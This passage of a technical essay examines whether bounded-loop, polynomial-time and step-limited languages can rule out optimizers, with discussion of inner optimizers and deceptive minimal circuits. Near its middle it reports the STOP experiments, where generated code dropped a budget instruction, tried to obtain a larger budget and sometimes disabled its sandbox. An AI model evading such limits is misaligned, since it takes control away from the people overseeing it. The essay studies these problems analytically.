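Putting a limit on that search turns it into a LOOP program. This program agrees with the original whenever the search finds a record within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found none. Everything an optimizer does with its candidates already happens inside T, whose loops are bounded. Unrestricted languages add only the ability to start a run without setting a limit on its length.

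### How high the limit can go

The practical importance of that freedom depends on how high a limit a LOOP program can set. matklad uses 2^(2^n) steps as his main example, where n is the size of the input. Seven lines calculate 2^N, by starting from one and doubling N times:

```
X = 0
X = X + 1
LOOP N
  LOOP X
    X = X + 1
  END
END
```

Copying X into N and running the same seven lines again gives 2^(2^n), so the calculation takes 15 lines. The result is about 4.3 billion for n = 5, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for n = 7, and 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, for n = 9. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations in its history.

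If we replace n with n + 9, the limit exceeds Lloyd's figure even for the shortest inputs. So for any program in any language, there is a LOOP program that gives the same output on every run that could have finished since the universe began, though it may not be as fast or as short.

matklad concludes that there's no practical difference between a program that never halts and one that halts after a billion years. Anyone who needs protection from the former also needs it from the latter, and only a step counter provides both.

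The essay is about configuration languages, which describe how other software should be set up. Their designers often advertise that these languages are not Turing-complete. The essay argues that the designers really want other properties: the same result on every run, a precise specification, no access to files or secrets, and simple programs. Some also want guarantees about running time. It describes two ways to provide them, which are to make the work plainly proportional to the size of the input or to have a counter stop the program.

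Two of these properties matter for the proposal to restrict machine-written code. Cutting off access to files and secrets limits what the program can learn and affect, whatever loops it contains. Banning recursion and unbounded loops might also make code simpler, matklad concedes, though he is not sure. His reason is that writing roundabout code might annoy a programmer enough to look for a simple solution. It is probably less of a nuisance for an AI system that can write tens of thousands of lines.

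### What bounded loops cannot do

The restriction does remove some computations. The best-known example is the Ackermann function, which has three equations in its usual modern form:

A(0, y) = y + 1
A(x + 1, 0) = A(x, 1)
A(x + 1, y + 1) = A(x, A(x + 1, y))

A program that follows these equations always halts, because each new call either lowers the first argument or keeps it the same and lowers the second, which cannot go on forever. But the values soon become enormous. A(1, y) is y + 2, A(2, y) is 2y + 3, A(3, y) is 2^(y+3) − 3, and A(4, y) is an exponential tower of y + 3 twos, minus 3. A(4, 1) is 65,533, and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits.

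For any fixed x, a LOOP program can compute the Ackermann function A(x, y) for every y, but a larger x requires more deeply nested loops. Each program has a fixed nesting depth, so no single LOOP program can compute A(x, y) for all x and y. Zimmermann proves this by showing that the results of a program with n nested loops can grow only so fast, and that the Ackermann function exceeds this limit once x is large enough.

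Some functions that no LOOP program can compute have small values. One is a variant of the earlier function that runs program n on input n. Instead of adding one to the result, it returns 1 if the result is 0, and 0 otherwise. By the simulation theorem, a LOOP program could replace any program that always finished within a primitive recursive bound. Any program that computes a function outside LOOP must therefore exceed every such bound, including 2^(2^(n+9)), on some inputs. On inputs where it exceeds that particular bound, it would need more steps than Lloyd's universe could supply.

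#### An interpreter for the language in itself

LOOP also cannot express its own universal interpreter, a LOOP program that would take the number of any LOOP program, along with an input, and run that program on the input to the end. If it could, another LOOP program could take a number n, run program n on input n, and add one to the result. Given its own number, this second program would have to return one more than it returns, which is impossible. The interpreter with a step limit avoids this contradiction because it sometimes stops before the program it is running has finished.

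Computer scientists long believed that every total language had this limitation, but in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg (2016) built a self-interpreter for one, F-omega. F-omega is typed, meaning a checker rejects any program that applies an operation to the wrong kind of data. In their system, the type of a program's representation depends on the program's type. The contradiction requires running a program on its own representation, which the type checker can reject beforehand.

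The result depends heavily on what counts as an interpreter. Brown and Palsberg's interpreter takes a program's representation and recovers the program. In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016), the logician Andrej Bauer found that their conditions allow a self-interpreter for practically any total language that can encode numbers and pairs. He thought his own construction abused the definition because it lacked the good structure of theirs, and he asked for a better one.

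Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, considered an interpreter closer to the ones programmers use. It receives programs as plain data, checks their types itself, and returns an error message if the check fails. They argue that F-omega cannot contain such an interpreter if it comes with a way to join a program's code to the code of its input. The old contradiction returns because the type checker no longer prevents a program from being applied to its own code. LOOP has no type restrictions of this kind because every value is a whole number, so the classical result holds without qualification.

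This limitation again matters little in practice. A LOOP program can still run other programs, whether written in LOOP or in an unrestricted language, for 2^(2^n) steps, but some of them may not finish within that limit.

#### Searching until something turns up

Finally, a LOOP program cannot perform an open-ended search. An unrestricted program can look through all possible proofs of a theorem, shortest first, and will find one if it exists. A LOOP program has to set a limit before it starts searching. If the shortest proof lies beyond that limit, the program can report only that it found no proof within the limit.

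### Whether the danger lies in what is lost

A defender of the exclusion claim could accept all of this and still argue that small planners like the one above are harmless, and that a really powerful AI would need capabilities that bounded loops lack: open-ended search, the ability to run arbitrary programs, or the ability to rewrite itself without limit. The assumptions that Gumbau Mezquita and Alfonseca and colleagues made about very powerful AI fit this view.

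Every program ever run, including any that has done damage, has taken finitely many steps up to any given moment. Suppose an unrestricted optimizer runs for a hundred years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, for a total of about 3 × 10²⁷ steps. A bounded loop with 2⁹² passes can simulate the whole run step by step. If the optimizer finds a harmful plan in its fortieth year, the simulation finds the same plan after the same number of simulated steps. Information that arrives during the run changes what the optimizer works on, but the number of steps is still finite.

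Open-ended search gives the unrestricted program an advantage only if what it is looking for lies beyond the copy's step limit, and in that case it wouldn't have found it within the century either. Self-modification gives the unrestricted program no advantage, because a simulated machine can keep its instructions on its tape and rewrite them there, which the simulation handles like any other change to the tape. Zimmermann's step function runs arbitrary programs, up to the limit.

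The remaining difference is that the copy stops when the century is over, while the original continues. This could matter to someone who worries about what a program might do in the very distant future. But the proposal's supporters worry about orders that go out tonight, and a guarantee that the program will eventually halt does not rule out any of them.

A low limit on the number of steps, however, can end the search before the planner has tried every plan. If the planner had to stop after a million uses of its model, it would have tried only 100,000 of its 1,048,576 plans.

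## Which optimizers fit within limits of time and memory

The planner runs out of model uses because it tries whole plans one at a time. Many of those plans pass through the same positions, and the best way to continue from a position doesn't depend on how the vehicle got there. Backward induction exploits this by working from the last move to the first. Write V(t, p) for the highest score the vehicle can reach from position p with t moves left. Then

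V(0, p) = SCORE(p)
V(t + 1, p) = max over m of V(t, NEXT(p, m))

where m ranges over the four moves. The program fills in 1,000 values for t = 0, uses them to calculate the 1,000 values for t = 1, and continues up to t = 10. Each of the ten rounds looks up four moves from 1,000 positions, so the program uses its model 10 × 1,000 × 4 = 40,000 times instead of 10,485,760 times. If it also records the best move for each entry, it has the best plan from every starting position. For twenty moves, it needs 80,000 uses, and the planner that tries everything needs about 22 trillion.

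Backward induction consists of three nested bounded loops, and it counts as an optimizer for the same reason the planner does. A limit of a million model uses is too low for one method of solving the planning problem but well above what another needs. What a resource bound excludes therefore depends on the best method for each problem.

### Languages that allow only polynomial time

A step counter can limit any program to a polynomial number of steps, but some languages guarantee such a limit through their grammar. They remove a feature of LOOP that lets the result of one loop set the count of another. This feature makes running times grow very quickly. In the seven lines that calculate 2^N, for example, the inner loop runs X times and doubles X, so it runs twice as often on the next pass.

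Alan Cobham found the first way to prevent this in the 1960s. His scheme, bounded recursion on notation, works through the digits of a number instead of counting up to it, so a number near a million takes 20 passes, one for each binary digit. A program could still double the length of its result at every digit, so Cobham also required the result of each new function to stay within a length set by an existing function. Covino and Pani recount in *Predicative Recursion, Diagonalization, and Slow-growing Hierarchies of Time-bounded Programs* that this scheme generates exactly the functions computable in polynomial time.

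Under Cobham's rule, the programmer has to supply the length limit. In 1992 Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook found a rule that needs no explicit limit. They sort the inputs of every function into "normal" and "safe". Only a normal input may control a recursion, and the result of a recursive step may be used only as a safe input. In the program for 2^N, X is a result of the outer loop, so it would count as safe, and LOOP X would break the rule. A checker can spot this by reading the program's text.

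Covino and Pani developed a version in which the exponent can also be read from the program's text. Programs with one level of iteration run in linear time, and each further application of safe recursion raises the exponent by one. They proved that a program at level k takes at most about l × n^k steps, where l is the length of its definition and n the length of its main inputs. A program of length 50 at level 2, with an input of 1,000 symbols, would finish within about 50 million steps, a bound the wholesaler's staff could use, unlike those that Meyer and Ritchie calculated.

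In the same proof, Covino and Pani use the step-limited simulation again, with a lower limit, to show that level k covers everything a register machine can compute within some multiple of n^k steps. A program written in any other language, including an optimizer, therefore has a counterpart in this one if it finishes in polynomial time.

In Martin Hofmann's method, each item in a list comes with one credit, and each recursive call over the list uses one up. Programs can't copy credits, so a list of 100 items allows at most 100 calls. *Hey Pentti, We Did It Again!* (Tomkins-Flanagan, Hanley and Kelly, 2025) adopts a language that combines credits with numbered levels. A recursion may contain another only at a lower level, which limits the nesting and therefore the exponent in the running time. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, fits within these rules.

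Tomkins-Flanagan and colleagues chose the language to help with program synthesis, in which a machine searches for a program that achieves a goal. Marcus Hutter had shown that finding the program that best predicts an arbitrary environment is incomputable, partly because of the halting problem. Even with limits on program length and running time, an exhaustive search takes exponential time. A polynomial-time language excludes programs that would never halt or would take more than polynomial time, so the search doesn't have to consider them. Tomkins-Flanagan and colleagues believe that such languages still cover "essentially all useful programs".

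They offer that judgement in passing, without a proof. It is plausible for the kind of program a wholesaler needs, and if it is right, it counts against the exclusion claim, since many useful programs are optimizers. The paper also shows that the restriction can help an optimizer, because a search over programs goes faster when every candidate is sure to halt soon. How much faster is still unknown. Tomkins-Flanagan and colleagues expect that finding an optimal program will still be hard, and they haven't shown that any such language allows programs to be synthesized in polynomial time.

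### What polynomial time is enough to optimize exactly

The route planner described earlier tries up to 109,601 routes between two of ten towns. A better program keeps a table of the shortest distance it has found to each town. In every round, it checks for each road whether taking it would shorten the distance to the town at its end. After k rounds, no route of k roads or fewer is shorter than the distance in the table. The shortest route never visits a town twice, so with ten towns it has at most nine roads. Even if every town has a direct road to every other, there are only 90 roads, counting each direction separately, so nine rounds take 810 checks. With 100 towns, the program needs at most 980,100 checks, while trying every route could mean trying more than 10¹⁵⁴.

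Linear programming also has an exact polynomial-time method, but most textbooks first teach a solver that climbs from corner to corner. That solver is usually fast, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which a standard version visits every corner. With 50 quantities to choose, that can mean 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that another method always finishes in polynomial time. It keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that must contain a solution if one exists. At each step it cuts away a half that can't contain one and draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. A program can calculate beforehand how many steps are enough, so the method fits in a bounded loop. A polynomial-time language may therefore exclude the textbook solver, but it will allow a program that uses Khachiyan's result to find equally profitable orders.

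Backward induction also works when the results of moves depend on chance. If a move can lead to several positions, the program replaces the single value V(t, NEXT(p, m)) with the average value of the possible next positions, weighted by their probabilities. With 1,000 positions, four moves from each, and every move able to lead to any position, looking ten moves ahead takes 10 × 1,000 × 4 × 1,000 = 40 million multiplications. The result is the best possible policy for that model and that number of moves, and it includes a move for every position that chance could produce along the way.

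These figures are polynomial in the number of positions, but that number can be enormous. A warehouse with 1,000 products and ten possible stock levels for each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ positions, too many for any program to list in a table, although a description of the warehouse fits on a few pages. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that plans exactly from such compact descriptions in general, so a practical program has to exploit some regularity, for example by treating most products separately, or settle for an approximation.

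### What is out of reach if P and NP differ

A linear-programming solver might recommend 2.5 pallets of soap. If the staff can order only whole pallets, the problem becomes integer programming, which is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time program can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, the class of problems that programs can solve in polynomial time. If so, no polynomial-time program solves every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly.

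Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can solve every case of an NP-hard problem exactly, but a program that isn't polynomial can still be practical. Suppose a lorry can carry 20,000 kg and there are 1,000 crates to choose from, each with a value and a weight in whole kilograms. Choosing the most valuable load is NP-hard. A program can solve it by finding the best load for every capacity from 1 to 20,000 kg, using only the first crate, then the first two, and so on. This takes about 1,000 × 20,000 = 20 million steps. The method isn't polynomial, because one more digit in the capacity makes the work ten times longer, but the capacities of real lorries don't grow that much.

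More generally, limits that depend on input size don't rule out any kind of optimizer at any one size. The planner with 1,048,576 plans runs in polynomial time because the number of plans is a constant written into the program. Under a limit of n³ steps, a program can take a trillion steps on a stock list of 10,000 symbols, and it can use them all for exhaustive search.

The program could also approximate the best load. It could load crates in order of value per kilogram, starting with the highest, until one doesn't fit, then take either that load or the crate that didn't fit, whichever is worth more. If every crate fits on the lorry by itself, the result is always worth at least half as much as the best load. For some other problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other, no polynomial-time program can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best answer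 unless P equals NP.

Many programs find good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. Local search starts with any order, tries small changes, and keeps those that help. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017), most general-purpose search heuristics can't recognize an optimum, so they don't halt by themselves. A step counter can stop them as well as any other method. The program then returns the best candidate it has seen, which will be somewhat worse with a smaller step limit.

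Bloggers disagree about how much these results constrain AI. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* emphasizes that exact solutions will still take a lot of computation however clever the engineering, although good-enough ones can often be found quickly. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because a system can exploit regularities in a particular case or avoid the problem altogether. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionately large gains.

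They agree on the mathematics but disagree about how often an approximate answer is good enough. Secure encryption requires nearly every key to be hard to find, and a rough guess at the key is useless to an attacker. A hidden optimizer in the reordering program has a much easier task, because an order that raises the favoured supplier's sales by 19% when 20% was possible does almost as much harm as the best one.

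### Limits on memory

A search can look at trillions of positions with limited memory because it can discard each position once it has dealt with it. The game program that listed all its final positions and then shrank the list needed room for every entry. Depth-first search instead follows one line of play to its end, scores it, steps back one move, and tries the next alternative. At each level, it has to store only the position, the move it is trying, and the best result so far.

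The program's memory use grows in proportion to the number of moves it looks ahead. With 30 moves to choose from at each turn, looking ten moves ahead means scoring 30¹⁰ positions, about 590 trillion. If the notes for one level take 100 bytes, the program needs only 1,000 bytes for all ten levels. Looking twenty moves ahead would need only 2,000 bytes but would take an impossible amount of time.

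PSPACE is the class of problems that programs can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. It contains all of NP, because a program can check every candidate solution in turn and reuse the same memory each time. A polynomial limit on memory alone therefore still allows exhaustive search.

A memory limit implies a time limit. If a program without outside input returns to an earlier configuration, it will repeat itself forever, so a program that halts can pass through each configuration at most once. But 100 bits of working memory have 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to go through them.

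A useful search fits into those 100 bits. Suppose the program and the map are in read-only storage and don't count toward the limit, and the map's scores go up to 1,000. An 18-move plan takes 36 bits, at two bits per move. The program needs 36 bits for the plan it is trying, 36 for the best plan so far, 10 for the vehicle's position, 10 for the best score, and 5 to count moves, for a total of 97. That is enough to try all 4¹⁸ plans, about 69 billion, and return the best.

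Backward induction doesn't fit in 100 bits of memory, because it needs a table of 1,000 values, or 10,000 bits. With a limit of a million model uses as well, the ten-move problem is also out of reach for the planner that tries everything. Limits on time and memory together thus exclude more than either does alone. Local search still fits within both. A ten-move plan has 30 neighbours that differ in one move, and testing all of them takes 300 model uses, so the program has enough for more than 3,000 rounds of improvement. If it gets stuck on a plan that no single change improves, it can start again from another one.

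### A fixed number of steps

The effect of an absolute budget is easiest to calculate for blind search, which draws candidates at random without using earlier results. The best of N candidates will, on average, rank in about the top 1/N of all possibilities, which is about log₂ N bits of optimization in Yudkowsky's measure. A budget of 2⁴⁰ trials, roughly a trillion, gives about 40 bits, and a forty-first bit requires roughly another trillion trials.

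In practice, this limit prevents a search from finding some targets. A 128-bit encryption key is one of 2¹²⁸ candidates, and if nothing distinguishes a nearly correct key from any other wrong key, 2⁴⁰ trials have about a 1 in 3 × 10²⁶ chance of finding it. But the limit is far too loose to prevent the optimization seen in the wholesaler's problem. The order that favoured one supplier showed 8 bits of optimization, and blind search gets about that much from 256 trials.

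Most problems also have more structure than an encryption key, and a program that uses that structure can get many more bits from the same number of steps. This means no single formula for converting steps into bits holds for all problems. Suppose the wholesaler can order either a small or a large quantity of each of 1,000 products. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible orders, so picking the best one takes 1,000 bits. A blind search with a trillion trials would get about 40. But if each product's profit doesn't depend on the quantities of the others, the program can compare the two quantities for each product separately and find the best order with 2,000 evaluations.

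Chess shows the effect in a problem whose parts do depend on each other. With 35 moves in every position, a program that looks four moves ahead has 35⁴ = 1,500,625 final positions to score. Alpha-beta pruning skips those that can't affect the choice. Suppose the program has established that one move guarantees at least 5 points. It then considers another, and the first reply it checks would leave it with 3. That move is worth at most 3, so the program can reject it without checking the opponent's other 34 replies.

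The answer is the same as that of the full search. If the program happens to try the best moves first, the number of positions it has to score falls to

35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449

In general, for b moves per position and an even depth d, the best case is 2b^(d/2) − 1 positions instead of b^d, so the program can search nearly twice as deep with the same number of positions. With about 1.54 million positions, it could look seven moves ahead instead of four. A poor move ordering reduces the saving, and in the worst case there is none, so chess programmers put much effort into guessing which moves are good and trying those first.

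Pruning is clumsier in LOOP because the program must still run through the passes it would otherwise skip, even if a flag makes them empty. This reduces the saving, but most of it remains. In the best case, four nested loops would make 47,740 passes in total, most of them empty, compared with 1,544,760 for the full search.

#### A code improver on a budget

An optimizer that improves other programs, and itself, can also work within fixed limits. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program, the improver, that uses a language model to generate candidate improvements to a piece of code, scores them, and returns the best. They then ran the improver on its own code. The user sets the number of repetitions beforehand, so STOP's outer loop is bounded. In their mathematical analysis, every program has a fixed limit on its running time, can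 read a clock that counts its steps, and can run other programs with a timeout. A program that exceeds the limit counts as a failure and scores zero.

Despite these limits, STOP produced improvers that use search. With GPT-4, the language model in the main experiments, their methods included genetic algorithms, beam search, which keeps and expands the few best candidates, and simulated annealing, a local search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. Zelikman and colleagues tested an improver from the fourth round on five tasks it had not worked on before. On 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem of satisfying many logical conditions at once, the score rose from 21% with the original improver to 75%. On Maxcut, another NP-hard problem, it rose from 59% to 74%. Both tasks had short time limits. The language model itself stayed the same throughout. With the weaker GPT-3.5, STOP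 rarely produced better improvers.

When the budget in these experiments was only an instruction, with nothing to enforce it, most programs stayed within it at first. Those that exceeded it scored better, so the improver selected them. Later versions often dropped the instruction as a "simplification". In at least one case, the generated code tried to create a new language-model object with a larger budget. Of 10,000 improvements that GPT-4 wrote, 0.42% turned off a sandbox meant to confine the code, and a warning against doing so didn't lower the rate. A step counter therefore has to be outside the program it limits, where the program can't edit it.

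### Whether tight limits discourage inner optimizers

The examples above are programs that somebody designed, but resource limits might also prevent a training process from producing an optimizer that nobody intended. This idea first appeared as a conjecture about Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops and so always finish after a fixed amount of work. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem never contains a "daemon", a system with goals of its own that solves the problem only because doing so serves those goals. He argued that a daemon has to work out whether solving the problem serves its goals, and that a smaller circuit could leave out this step and just solve the problem.

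That intuition suggests only that the deliberation about cooperating is superfluous, so any search that helps to solve the problem could stay. A circuit that performs the 40,000 look-ups of backward induction would have no such deliberation to remove. Christiano also saw an obstacle to a proof, because there may be no efficient way to extract the smaller circuit from the larger one if the daemon's workings are thoroughly scrambled.

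Hubinger and colleagues put forward a stronger conjecture that does concern search: neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be an optimizer in their sense. They called it speculative. Their reasoning starts from a simple model of where the work of optimization takes place. Let P be the bits of optimization that training supplies, x the bits that the trained program supplies each time it runs, f(x) the cost in training of producing a program that can do this, and N the number of situations that each need a different policy. Each situation then gets

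(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and training favours the x that makes this largest. Suppose P is 1,000 and a program that contributes 10 bits of search costs 200 to produce. With one situation, search gives 800 + 10 = 810 bits, fewer than the 1,000 that training supplies without it. With 100 situations, search gives 8 + 10 = 18 bits, and training alone gives 10. A resource bound puts a ceiling on x, but a ceiling of a million blind trials still allows about 20 bits. On this model, a tight limit makes inner search less attractive when situations are few, and varied surroundings can outweigh it.

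Evan Hubinger himself soon argued, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), that penalizing running time can't be the whole solution. He considers tasks such as "classify this image according to these training examples", where the fastest solution might be to search for a good model and then run it. The smallest circuit for a large mixture of such tasks would have to contain that search. Nothing biases the search toward small or fast models, so it could find one that behaves well on the examples and badly elsewhere.

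The argument assumes that searching is sometimes fastest. A commenter disputed this, asking why the fastest program wouldn't simply contain the right policy, if one exists. Hubinger replied that size counts against a circuit as well as depth, so a lookup table becomes too large once there are enough tasks. For finding the minimum of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, he expected something like step-by-step descent to do best. The commenter accepted the point about tables but still expected good direct heuristics to beat general learning. Neither side has a proof, and the answer probably depends on the problem.

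The 2022 blog post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues most forcefully that training does not favor search, by which it means what Demski calls selection. Programmers like search because it makes programs short, but training a neural network adjusts a computation of fixed size. The post gives an example with 50 consecutive steps, 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Any capacity used to compare candidates is unavailable for a better direct policy.

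This is a good reason to expect less inner search under a fixed budget, but the argument in the post has two stated limits. It covers only search, so training could still produce a controller that steers towards a goal. It also makes an exception for environments with few shortcuts, such as random mazes. Later findings fit that exception. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that a network trained to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban extends plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and abandons the last steps of a plan that fails. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports signs of search inside a Sokoban-playing network.

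The claim that limits exclude inner optimizers might hold under a different definition, for example if an inner optimizer is a new agent that a program creates and gives a large share of its own resources. A polynomial-time language might make that impossible under suitable definitions. But it would still allow the route planner, the linear-programming solver and backward induction, because they create no agents.

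For the wholesaler, moreover, the argument about training favors explicit search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* suggests that an AI that writes code will share human programmers' preference for explicit search with a simple objective. Where a time limit does discourage search, the optimization may happen during training instead. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to make training work out more of the useful heuristics in advance and build them into the program.

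## Optimization done before the program runs

In the ten-move planning problem, work done in advance can replace search entirely. The best moves that backward induction finds fill a table of 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 entries, one for each position and each number of moves left. Each entry is one of four moves and takes 2 bits, so the whole table takes 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes. The program that steers the vehicle then needs only a few lines:

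```
T = 10
LOOP 10
  P = SENSOR
  DRIVE TABLE(T, P)
  T = T - 1
END
```

This program makes ten look-ups and does as well as the planner that uses its model 10,485,760 times. Backward induction used the model 40,000 times, but it ran only once, perhaps on another computer years earlier, so a step counter on the vehicle's program doesn't count those uses.

The best plan from a single starting position would take only 20 bits to store, but it would fail as soon as the vehicle skidded off course. With the full table, the program looks up the best move from wherever the vehicle ends up, so the table is a stored policy.

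The program contains neither SCORE nor NEXT. Someone reading it would find no objective and no model of the map, and would have to guess the vehicle's destination from 10,000 moves. As with the chess table, a new goal would require a new table.

The wholesaler's program could work the same way. Suppose someone once ran an optimizer to find which orders, among those the staff would accept, most increased one supplier's sales, and then saved the results as rules such as "if fewer than 40 cases of soap are left, order 60 from this supplier". Each night the program would only compare stock levels with thresholds. It would comply with a ban on search and a limit of a few thousand steps, though a limit on program length could rule out larger sets of rules.

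### Endgame tables in chess

Chess programmers have used tables like this for decades. An endgame table gives the result under perfect play of every position with only a few pieces on the board. Programmers compute it by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from the end of the game. They first mark every checkmate as lost for the player who is mated. A position is won if some move leads to one that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. They apply these two rules until no more positions can be marked, and the unmarked positions are draws.

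A program with such a table plays perfectly without looking far ahead. In one endgame with seven pieces, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, which is too far ahead for any practical search to reach. The program still compares candidates if it looks up the result of each legal move and picks the best. Storing the best move for each position would remove that comparison.

These tables grow quickly with the number of pieces. In one widely used compressed format, the tables for up to five pieces take about 1 gigabyte, the six-piece tables add about 150 gigabytes, and the seven-piece tables add about 17 terabytes. A chess game starts with 32 pieces. The seven-piece tables cover about 4 × 10¹⁴ positions, while the computer scientist John Tromp estimates that chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions.

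### Training a network to replace the table

A program can avoid storing a table if the entries follow a pattern. The thermostat rule replaces a list of every possible temperature, and the square-root formula replaces a list of order sizes. Nobody knows a short formula for good chess moves, but training a neural network can produce a long approximate one.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well this works. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in about 530 million positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken 24 years on a single processor. They then trained networks to predict these estimates directly from the position and the move. The largest network had 270 million parameters,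 the adjustable numbers in a network, or about one for every 57 estimates.

The program uses the network to score each legal move, then plays the move with the highest score. It never calculates the opponent's reply. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so memorization can't explain the result.

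Programs that search are still stronger. Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament between several programs, two of which played both with their usual tree search and with only a network that proposes moves:

| Program | Rating without tree search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter network | 2299 | not tested |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | not tested | 2711 |

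A gap of 412 points means that Stockfish, the network's teacher, would score about nine points out of ten against it. The network also had trouble finishing games it had nearly won. Many moves then looked equally good, and it could switch back and forth between winning plans without completing any. In its Lichess games, when the five best moves all had winning chances above 99%, Stockfish chose among them. Search therefore contributed somewhat to the program's grandmaster rating.

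More recent work also finds an advantage for search. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) notes that looking just one move ahead with a network that evaluates positions still beats networks that predict the move directly. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size and tested it on positions unlike those in its training data. It consistently chose legal moves and found good ones in unfamiliar puzzles. But in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, it was weaker than programs that search. One would expect this weakness in a stored policy, since search can work out an unfamiliar position from scratch. The gap was smaller in games against Lichess users, so a stored policy may be good enough against ordinary opponents.

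### How much training replaces how much search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search can be replaced by training in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. On the largest board, he tested snapshots with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. Ten times as much computation in training reduced the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, for the same playing strength.

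At this rate, a hundred times as much training makes up for cutting the search tree from 225 nodes to one. Jones had expected computation during play to be much more effective than that. His explanation is that a search during play has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the moves for all of them. But training happens once, and every later game benefits from it.

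The exact rate may apply only to Hex on small boards. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar gains from more training in Connect Four and Pentago, but this supports only the training half of the exchange. Still, the Hex result shows a weakness in the exclusion claim, because a step limit applies to the program when it runs, and whoever trains the program can compensate by training it more.

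### A forward pass as a circuit of fixed depth

Language models and the chess networks above are mostly transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or squares of a chessboard, and processes them in a fixed series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one token to another, and further arithmetic then updates each token separately. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The number of operations depends only on the network's size and the input's length, so every forward pass halts after a number of steps known in advance.

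In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer's forward pass can solve only problems in a complexity class called TC⁰, assuming that the number of bits in each of the network's internal numbers is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ consists of problems that circuits can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length, but the depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay constant. Roughly, these are the problems that a computer with enough parallel processors can solve in constant time. Merrill and Sabharwal argue that the parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at huge scale also limits what one pass can compute.

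TC⁰ lies within polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe it is much smaller. A TC⁰ circuit can still search. It can try all 1,048,576 ten-move plans in parallel, because each plan takes only ten look-ups in a row, and then compare their scores. This takes many gates but only a fixed depth, however large the map. The circuit probably couldn't follow plans whose length grows with the map, because each look-up depends on the one before.

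Like other limits that depend on input size, the result rules out nothing at one fixed size. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so a large enough circuit of constant depth could contain the complete table of best moves. For real networks, the number of layers is the tighter limit. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller networks with the same number of parameters but different depths. The network with two layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, the one with eight solved 79.5%, and the one with sixteen solved 81.3%. Increasing the depth to 32 layers brought no further gain.

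A language model can get around the fixed depth by writing out intermediate steps, because each token it generates becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that with polynomially many intermediate tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. If the number of tokens is capped, this process is a bounded loop around the forward pass. With a polynomial cap, the model could in principle carry out backward induction for a number of moves that grows with the map.

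### Playing well without search, and searching within a fixed number of steps

A program can act well without searching, and a program with a fixed number of steps can contain a search. The chess results make these two findings easy to confuse. The vehicle's table is a clear example of the first, since we know everything the program does. The 270-million-parameter network is less clear, because nobody wrote look-ahead into it but training may have produced some in its layers.

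Researchers studying what happens inside a network often begin with a probe, a small statistical model trained to predict some piece of information from the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes). For example, a probe might use activations from the middle of a chess network to predict the player's move after next.

The standard objection is that a successful probe may have found only a correlate. The probe might be working out the answer itself, or the information might be present in the network without affecting what it does. Researchers can test the first by training the same probe on a network with random parameters. To test the second, they have to change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

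### Look-ahead in a chess network

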